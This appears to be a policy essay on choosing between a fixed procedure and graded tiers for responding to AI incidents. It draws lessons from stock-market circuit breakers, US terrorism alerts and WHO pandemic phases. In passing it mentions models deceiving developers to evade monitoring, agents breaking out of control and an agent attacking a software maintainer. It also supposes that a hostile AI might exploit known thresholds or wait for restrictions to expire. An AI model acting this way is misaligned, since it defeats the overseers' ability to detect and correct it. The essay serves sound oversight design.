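The agency can lower this risk by keeping the order separate from the question of blame. It can restrict the functions, have customers change their passwords at once, and announce that the cause is still unknown. Meanwhile, diplomats can privately ask the foreign government about the servers. The wording of the order also matters, because a ban on users of one nationality looks hostile whatever the reason for it, while a limit on what agents can do looks like a repair.

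If there really was an attack and the agency doesn't name a culprit, the attackers may feel safe enough to continue, and hospitals in other countries may not know that they are targets. The agency can warn those hospitals without saying who was responsible, by sharing the server addresses and a description of the unauthorised accounts.

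## Can officials tell which tier an AI incident belongs in?

Before the agency in the agent-service case could order its second-tier response, someone had to judge that the incident was too serious for closer monitoring but not serious enough for a suspension. A fixed procedure avoids most of this work because it has only one threshold, while a menu of four tiers has three. Officials have had trouble with even one threshold. In exercises they argued over whether they were facing a crisis at all, and California's AI incident law turned out not to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

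With more tiers to choose from, officials will misclassify more incidents, but their mistakes will usually be smaller. The choice between the designs therefore depends partly on how much worse a large mistake is than a small one.

### More mistakes, but smaller ones

In a hypothetical set of 240 incidents, true severity runs from 1 to 12, with 20 incidents at each level. Staff estimating severity rate half the incidents at each level correctly, a quarter one level too high and a quarter one level too low.

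Under a fixed procedure triggered at level 7, a wrong estimate matters only if it puts an incident on the wrong side of the trigger. Staff rate five of the 6s as 7s, so officials suspend the service when they should have done nothing. Staff also rate five of the 7s as 6s, so officials do nothing when they should have suspended it. These ten mistakes affect about 4 per cent of all incidents, and in each one the response is wrong by its full range.

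The menu divides the same scale into four tiers of three levels each. Officials misplace ten incidents at each of the three boundaries, or 30 in total (12.5 per cent), but each by only one tier. One tier is a third of the full range, so the average error is the same under both plans.

If a one-step error costs $10 million, the better plan depends on the cost of a full-range error:

| Cost of a full-range error | Fixed procedure (10 full-range errors) | Menu (30 one-step errors) |
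|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| $30 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $90 million | $900 million | $300 million |

For a service that hospitals and banks depend on, the bottom row is probably the most realistic, because a needless worldwide suspension does far more damage than a needless restriction. The top row fits a problem that spreads quickly, because restricting a few functions when only a suspension would have worked may be almost as bad as doing nothing.

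The example makes the menu look better than it should in two ways. First, minor incidents are usually more common than major ones, and a menu has a boundary among the minor ones. With twice as many incidents at levels 3 and 4, officials using the menu would make 40 mistakes, while those using the fixed procedure would still make ten. Second, mistakes next to a well-placed trigger are less serious than they look, since suspension and inaction would be about equally bad there. However, the table leaves out a drawback of the fixed procedure, which gives a 6 the same response as a 1 even if staff rate every incident perfectly.

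### Ten incidents and a flowchart

Real incidents don't come with a severity score that is at most one level out. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to sort ten documented cases. What they call escalation is a referral, in which national authorities pass an incident on for an international response. Their flowchart has three outcomes: escalate, send an alert that offers information or support, or discard. It asks about eight criteria in order:

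1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident in scope?
3. Does it call for immediate escalation, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control?
4. Is it part of a pattern?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a scale from 1 to 5?
6. Does it need an international response because it is spreading across borders?
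7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen elsewhere?

The researchers considered 27 possible criteria. They left out intent, because responders can rarely establish it when they first sort an incident. This is sensible, because finding out who is behind an incident can take a long time.

Five of the ten incidents escalated: the espionage campaign that used Claude, the Grok images, psychological harm among chatbot users, an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence, and the planting of Russian propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. Two led to alerts, one after a platform for AI agents left its database exposed and the other after an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. The flowchart discarded Israel's military targeting systems as out of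 scope. It also discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, and a Canadian school shooting that AI had not helped to cause.

The accused in the ricin case was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. If investigators had found that a model gave expert help with the poison, the same plot would have moved from the lowest outcome to the highest, immediate escalation. Because one missing fact could make that difference, a graded scheme can also place an incident at the wrong end of its range. The example with 240 incidents assumes this never happens.

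The Grok images were hard to rate for a different reason. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest in one passage that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity and the whole episode 4 or 5. But they report in another that the episode did not reach 4 in any category and escalated only because the harm had crossed borders. They thus gave the same incident two different ratings, even though they were not working in an emergency.

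The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role. But the researchers selected the ten cases themselves, partly to find weaknesses, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. They did not measure how often two independent teams would agree. Agencies would need that agreement rate to replace the invented error rates above with real ones.

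### Why serious incidents go unreported

An agency cannot assign a tier to an incident that nobody has reported. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require AI companies to report certain incidents, but Gomez and colleagues find four features of such rules that cause incidents to be missed.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill:

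- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

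Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. Waiting for confirmed harm is the first cause of missed incidents, because the company that notices a danger often cannot tell whether it led to harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but never find out whether the thief used them to hurt anyone. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one purpose of the EU's reporting rules, but the definition of a serious incident mostly depends on harm that has already happened.

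Companies' own thresholds can fail in a similar way. Before the Canadian shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent activity. It did not alert the police, because it judged the case below its threshold for a credible and imminent threat.

The second cause is that both laws treat each incident separately and have no rule for adding up small events that share a cause. In the agent-service case, an unexplained account at one firm would hardly be worth reporting, but the same thing at several unrelated firms on the same morning suggests a fault in the service. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that involve the same model, the same behaviour in different models, or the same pattern of use.

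The third difficulty is legal wording that staff cannot test quickly. An engineer has no practical way to check whether an AI system has infringed "obligations under Union law". SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they leave gaps. A cyberattack by a model that injured 40 people would fall short of the catastrophic threshold unless it also caused more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues want measurable substitutes agreed in advance, and point to the EU's rules for financial firms, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

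For the agent service, the agency could set the boundaries between tiers using facts that staff can check within an hour or so. Unauthorised actions at two unrelated customers might justify the second tier, and any such action at a hospital or bank might justify the third. The fourth might apply only if agents keep acting after the company has withdrawn their permissions. Officials could apply all of these tests without knowing the final damage or the cause.

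The fourth cause affects ongoing harms with no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If officials treat this as an incident, they will have to stay on alert indefinitely, but if they don't, they may not notice when it gets worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal range and acting when the number rises unusually far or fast.

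The Hugging Face break-in tested SB 53 three months after they published their paper. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned of the Hugging Face case because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

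In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. It wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would let officials hear about an incident before anyone had confirmed the harm.

Wider reporting would also give officials more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may influence theirs.

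### What officials did without agreed thresholds

In RAND Europe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. They had to decide under pressure when criminals' attacks using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, had grown from a routine problem into a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that, without clear triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

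Part of the difficulty was missing information. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not tell which systems needed help first. The government also had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT and had to depend on what its developer chose to share.

Officials also had political reasons to hesitate. The state had funded FlowGPT's developer, and acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with similar abilities, few safeguards and published weights. The government then lost the leverage it had over a single company, so it would have had fewer useful responses even if it had rated the incident correctly.

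Participants called for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. The exercises do not show how much these would have helped, because no group played the same crisis with thresholds in place. The officials were stuck on whether this was a national crisis, a yes-or-no question they would also have had to answer under a fixed procedure.

Loss of control is even harder to sort into a tier. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that the industry had no clear threshold for an emergency response and no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Developers relied on tests before release and on their own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

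Newer schemes still leave difficult judgements to officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's scheme has five warning levels. One of its designers explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from the third level to the fourth depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Officials would have to decide this while the AI system might be hiding what it was doing.

Some of the work can be done before an incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities and linking the results to thresholds and prepared safety measures. Such tests cannot identify what has gone wrong in a given incident, but they can narrow down what the model might be able to do next. Smith and colleagues report that rapid AI and cyber analysis was one of three priorities for the American officials and analysts in RAND's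 Robot Insurgency exercises, along with stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

### Automatic triggers or judgement

An agency can avoid some of these debates by using a measurement to set the tier. The main benefit is speed. The researchers who found the exposed database in Gomez and colleagues' sample got into it in under three minutes, before any committee could have met, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. SB 53, by comparison, gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

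The drawback is false alarms. If a monitor checked the agent service every hour and wrongly reported an emergency once in 1,000 checks, it would raise about nine false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year. If there were also two real emergencies that year and it caught both, fewer than one alarm in five would be real.

The cost of these alarms depends on the response they trigger. If each worldwide suspension costs customers $100 million and each restriction $5 million, as in an earlier example, nine false alarms a year would cost them about $900 million with automatic suspension and $45 million with automatic restriction. Requiring a second monitor to agree with the first could cut false alarms to about one a century if the two made mistakes independently, but monitors that read the same logs would probably make some of the same mistakes.

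This favours automatic triggers for mild measures that staff can quickly reverse, and human decisions for severe ones. A menu allows that split, whereas a fixed procedure with an automatic trigger would set off the most severe response even when the alarm is false. OpenAI compromises between automatic triggers and human decisions by having staff pause the activity if the alarm isn't dismissed within 30 minutes.

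Some dangers may justify a stronger automatic response. Gomez and colleagues would alert other countries without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. The same conditions could help an agency decide when to cut off a system automatically, but it would need better evidence first because a false shutdown does much more harm than a false alert.

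When the choice of tier depends on judgement, people can also choose one for the wrong reasons. A company may describe an incident as minor to avoid a suspension, and a minister may prefer a tier that does not embarrass a developer the government has funded. Officials may also choose a high tier so that nobody can accuse them of doing too little. A convenient choice is easier to hide in a menu of tiers than in one fixed procedure, because moving an incident down one tier is easier to defend than ignoring it.

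Automatic triggers move some of this pressure earlier, to when people write the thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing SB 53 before it passed, including by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The companies that supply the measurements can also influence the result, because they decide what to monitor and what counts as one incident.

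An agency could instead let agreed facts set a default tier and allow officials to depart from it if they record their reasons. In the agent-service case, altered patient records at a hospital would put the incident in the third tier at noon. The director could still keep hospitals connected, perhaps because doctors were using the service for urgent work, but would have to sign an explanation that investigators could read later.

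## How have tiers and single triggers worked in other fields?

Stock exchanges have used measured thresholds to trigger emergency trading halts since 1988. The US government had a five-level scale for terrorism warnings, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had six phases for influenza pandemics. All three caused problems, and officials changed them. An AI incident plan could have the same problems, depending on who can react to a threshold, who bears the burden of a restriction and what other people attach to a tier's name.

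### Stock-market halts in China and the United States

After a crash in mid-2015, Chinese regulators introduced a two-step circuit breaker. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7 per cent, it would stop for the rest of the day.

The rule first applied on Monday 4 January 2016. The index had fallen 5 per cent by 1.12 that afternoon, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, and the market closed for the day at 1.33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the first halt came at about 9.42, 12 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the index's fall reached 7 per cent in one minute, the German broadcaster DW reported. Investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule that night, and Shanghai's main index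 rose almost 2 per cent on Friday.

A spokesman for China's regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator could have foreseen that they were too low. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

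American exchanges had made a similar mistake. They introduced circuit breakers after share prices fell 22.6 per cent in a single day in October 1987. The exchanges set the thresholds in index points, which initially equalled falls of 12 and 19 per cent but became smaller percentages as share prices rose. They raised the thresholds in January 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, a fall of only 4.5 per cent stopped trading for half an hour. Trading resumed, and 24 minutes later prices had fallen far enough to close the market for the day.

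According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, the common view of the 1997 halts was that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may all have added to the selling.

In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Then, on 6 May 2010, the market dropped about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered them. Since 2012 the thresholds have been 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third stops it for the rest of the day.

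These halts had their first real test when Covid spread in March 2020. Prices fell past the 7 per cent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and on the 16th they did so one second after the market opened. They fell further after every halt, but the largest drop from the previous close was 12.2 per cent, on 16 March, which was short of the 13 per cent threshold.

| | First threshold | Next threshold | Effect of the next threshold | Time from reopening to the next threshold |
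|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 27 October 1997** | 4.5% | 7.1% | Market closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| **China, 4 January 2016** | 5% | 7% | Market closed for the day | About 6 minutes |
| **China, 7 January 2016** | 5% | 7% | Market closed for the day | About 1 minute |
| **United States, four days in March 2020** | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Never reached |

### How a halt can attract prices

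Traders had long suspected that a trading halt can pull prices towards the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models how this could happen even among investors who understand the rule perfectly.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell if the news gets worse. During a halt they cannot sell, and a further fall in the price could leave them unable to repay. So they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt begins. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

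Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and own 90 per cent of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90. In an open market the price would be about $99, close to the optimists' view. At the moment of a halt it would be $90. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the open-market price would already be about $95, so the drop would be smaller. (The dollar figures are invented, but the model gives the same surprising result, that a halt can do more damage when pessimists are few.)

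Optimists who see a halt coming start selling early, which lowers the price and makes the halt more likely. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that regulators who choose a threshold by studying prices from before the rule existed will underestimate how often trading will halt.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), compares the model with trading data from 2013 to 2020 for American stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a set price on a later date. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased and prices became more volatile, with volatility rising faster close to the threshold. This fits the model, but a market usually nears a threshold just after bad news, which also makes prices volatile.

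Other studies disagree about the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility in Chinese index futures stayed stable when a halt was near, although sudden price jumps became more likely. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that American traders held back just before the halts of March 2020 and that prices settled afterwards. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) studied nine halts in six countries that month and found that price movements accelerated before the halts, but trading volume fell in most cases.

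The MWCB Working Group, whose members run or use the system they were judging, concluded that the American thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent do not pull prices towards them, since the market kept falling after the first halt and then recovered without reaching the second threshold. Hui Chen, quoted by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working in the month of the halts. She thought it would probably have coped without them, though nobody can check this by observing the same days without halts.

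Even so, the American thresholds avoided the worst features of the Chinese ones. Since 1962 the main American index has fallen 7 per cent below the previous close on only 16 days, so ordinary bad news rarely sets off a halt. The second halt requires a further fall of six percentage points and lasts only another 15 minutes. In China, investors knew after the first halt that another small fall would stop them selling until the next day, and they had 15 minutes to consider this before trading resumed.

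### Who would rush before a suspension?

A threshold makes its own triggering more likely when people can see it approaching, expect to lose by waiting, and bring it closer by protecting themselves. A software fault doesn't react to a threshold, so the faulty update in the agent-service case would create accounts at the same rate however close the agency was to a suspension.

Customers who expected to lose the service could react, though. A bank might tell its agents to rush through a week's payments. This would bring a suspension closer only if the trigger counted something that the rush increased, such as total activity. A trigger that counted confirmed unauthorised actions would avoid the problem. The agency could also give customers less reason to rush, for example by promising hospitals that they could still read their records during a suspension.

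The danger is greater with a thief. If he knows the agency will cut off hospitals after one confirmed theft, he has a reason to take everything he wants from them at once. An AI system working against its operators might do the same if it learned the thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret would help against both, but it would make it harder for hospitals to prepare.

A fixed procedure doesn't solve this. Even with only one threshold, investors in the model sell early because they cannot act once the market has closed. People would have most reason to rush if the only prepared response were a worldwide suspension. A graded menu has a particular risk, which is that a mild first tier may serve mainly as a warning that a severe one is close. Officials can reduce this risk by setting the two tiers far enough apart for the first measure to work.

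The American halts also depended on practice. The exchanges test the system four times a year, and in March 2020 they stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time. But the main futures exchange, CME, had to stop its trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Similarly, if one company cut off AI agents automatically and another had to wait for a phone call, the agents could do a great deal in the minute before the second company acted.

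### A terrorism scale stuck in the middle

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour scale for the risk of terrorism. Green meant low risk, blue guarded, yellow elevated, orange high and red severe. Officials started at yellow and changed the level 17 times in eight years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*, but never lowered it to blue or green. They used red once, in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* still listed the country at yellow and airlines at orange.

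The scale had five levels, but only two were in normal use. The Heritage Foundation later argued that constant yellow and orange warnings had made the public stop paying attention. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reported that a government task force in 2009 found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Some critics also suspected the Bush administration of using the alerts for political purposes.

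The task force acknowledged that the department found it institutionally difficult to lower the level. Fear of blame probably explains much of this. If an attack followed a move from yellow to blue, people would remember who had approved it. An official who left the level at yellow for another month faced no comparable risk, and other people bore most of the burden. The meaning of the levels added to the difficulty, because few officials would have wanted to tell the public after 2001 that the risk of terrorism was low. It is also hard to say what evidence could have proved it.

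The task force wanted three alert levels instead of five, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). It also wanted "guarded" to become the normal level. Security Debrief quotes the task force as saying that "the escalators need to run both ways." After any increase, the alert would return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher.

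In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert, elevated and imminent. Normally neither was in force. Each alert described a particular threat and had an end date. In December 2015 the department added a milder notice, the bulletin, to describe general trends. Over the next few years it issued a new bulletin about every six months, often as the last one was about to expire. An end date can therefore make officials reconsider a warning, but they may still renew it.

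### Which AI restrictions would stay too long?

The Institute for Security and Technology's proposed warning scale for loss of control could get stuck in the same way. Isolated incidents in real use are enough to reach its second level, so if old incidents keep counting, the scale can never return to the first. Counting only incidents from, say, the past six months would let the scale drop back, though six months with no detected incidents could also mean that monitors had missed some.

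Restrictions on a particular service are easier to lift because someone is usually losing money. When the agency suspends an AI service, the company and its customers will keep complaining until it comes back. The governments that blocked Grok restored it within about three weeks. Closer monitoring is more likely to become permanent, because it annoys few people and no official wants to be the one who ended it too soon. The mildest tiers of a graded menu may therefore last longest. This is harmless if they impose little burden, but a company that is always under closer monitoring has no way to signal that something has changed.

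Fifteen-day limits would suit the lower tiers after an accident. An automatic end date would be dangerous against a hostile AI system, because the system might wait for the restriction to expire. The agency could still set a date on which a named official must renew the restriction and explain what evidence would allow its removal.

### Pandemic phases and vaccine contracts

WHO's upper phases for influenza depended on how widely a new virus was spreading between people, not on how ill it made them. After scientists identified a new strain of swine flu in April 2009, WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 4, and two days later to phase 5. EMA's *2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic* explains that the agency, which regulates medicines in the European Union, began preparing to authorise vaccines after the move to phase 4.

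WHO then stayed at phase 5 for six weeks. By mid-May it had counted more than 7,500 cases in 34 countries, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World (2009). But most cases were mild, and several governments, including Britain and Japan, asked WHO to consider severity before raising the phase again. WHO declared phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June.

The declaration mattered partly because of contracts that governments and drug companies had signed in advance. About a dozen rich countries had such contracts, but most governments had none. Some contracts gave health authorities the right to order vaccine from the manufacturer Baxter once there was a pandemic, Clinical Trials Arena reported. Others required manufacturers to switch to making pandemic vaccine, according to *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1*.

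Large orders followed. Pharmaceutical Commerce reported that France ordered 94 million doses for almost €1 billion, Britain ordered enough for its whole population, and the United States committed $884 million to vaccine ingredients in July. France vaccinated fewer than one person in ten and cancelled 50 million doses the following January.

This waste had causes other than the label. Governments chose how much to order, they expected each person to need two doses, though one was enough for most adults, and many people declined the vaccine. But a government that waited to learn how severe the disease was might have received its doses too late, because manufacturers needed months to produce a vaccine. Researchers later estimated that the disease killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

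WHO used "pandemic" to describe how far the virus had spread, but under the contracts the same word triggered an expensive response. Governments that worried about the response therefore had a reason to argue about whether to call the outbreak a pandemic. In 2013 WHO cut the six phases to four and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments, whatever the global phase.

### The missing level below an emergency

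WHO also has a broader warning for any disease that threatens several countries, the public health emergency of international concern. For years WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an expert committee advised three times against declaring an emergency before WHO declared one in July 2019. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was divided, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared an emergency a week later.

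An intermediate level might have let WHO warn governments in the first week, when it gave no formal alert (substitution up). It might also have given a divided committee a comfortable reason to delay the full declaration (substitution down). We can't tell from the history which would have been more common.

In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) to add a top level, the "pandemic emergency". The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes it as a new warning level. Rau's IAS's *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, an Indian study guide, defines it as a more serious class of the existing emergency, for a communicable disease that spreads widely, overwhelms health systems, causes great social and economic disruption and needs rapid international action. The amendments took effect in most countries on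 19 September 2025 and gave WHO no new powers (South Centre, 2025).

The ordinary emergency is now the lower of two levels, although its threshold has not changed. Committees may find it easier to declare because it is no longer the most alarming label available. This would resemble the compromise effect in the camera experiment, but it would not help with an outbreak that falls just short of the threshold.

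The new label may have automatic consequences too. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that countries adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency. That could get vaccines to poor countries that had none in 2009. The arrangement also gives governments and manufacturers a financial interest in whether WHO declares such an emergency.

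This feature is clearest in AI incident plans. California's SB 53 already attaches a reporting deadline to the label "critical safety incident", and contracts could attach much more. Suppose that hospitals' insurance policies stopped covering the agent service whenever the agency moved it to the second tier. The agency would intend only to restrict a few functions, but hospitals would disconnect the service completely. For them, the second tier would have the effect of the third, even though no official had chosen that. A director who knew about the policies might keep the service at the first tier to avoid this.

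The same could happen under a fixed procedure, but its only label already means a worldwide suspension, so insurers could add less to its effects. An agency with a graded menu can ask insurers and large customers in advance what they would do at each tier. It can also encourage them to base their contracts on facts that matter to them, such as whether agents have altered a hospital's records, rather than on the tier number.
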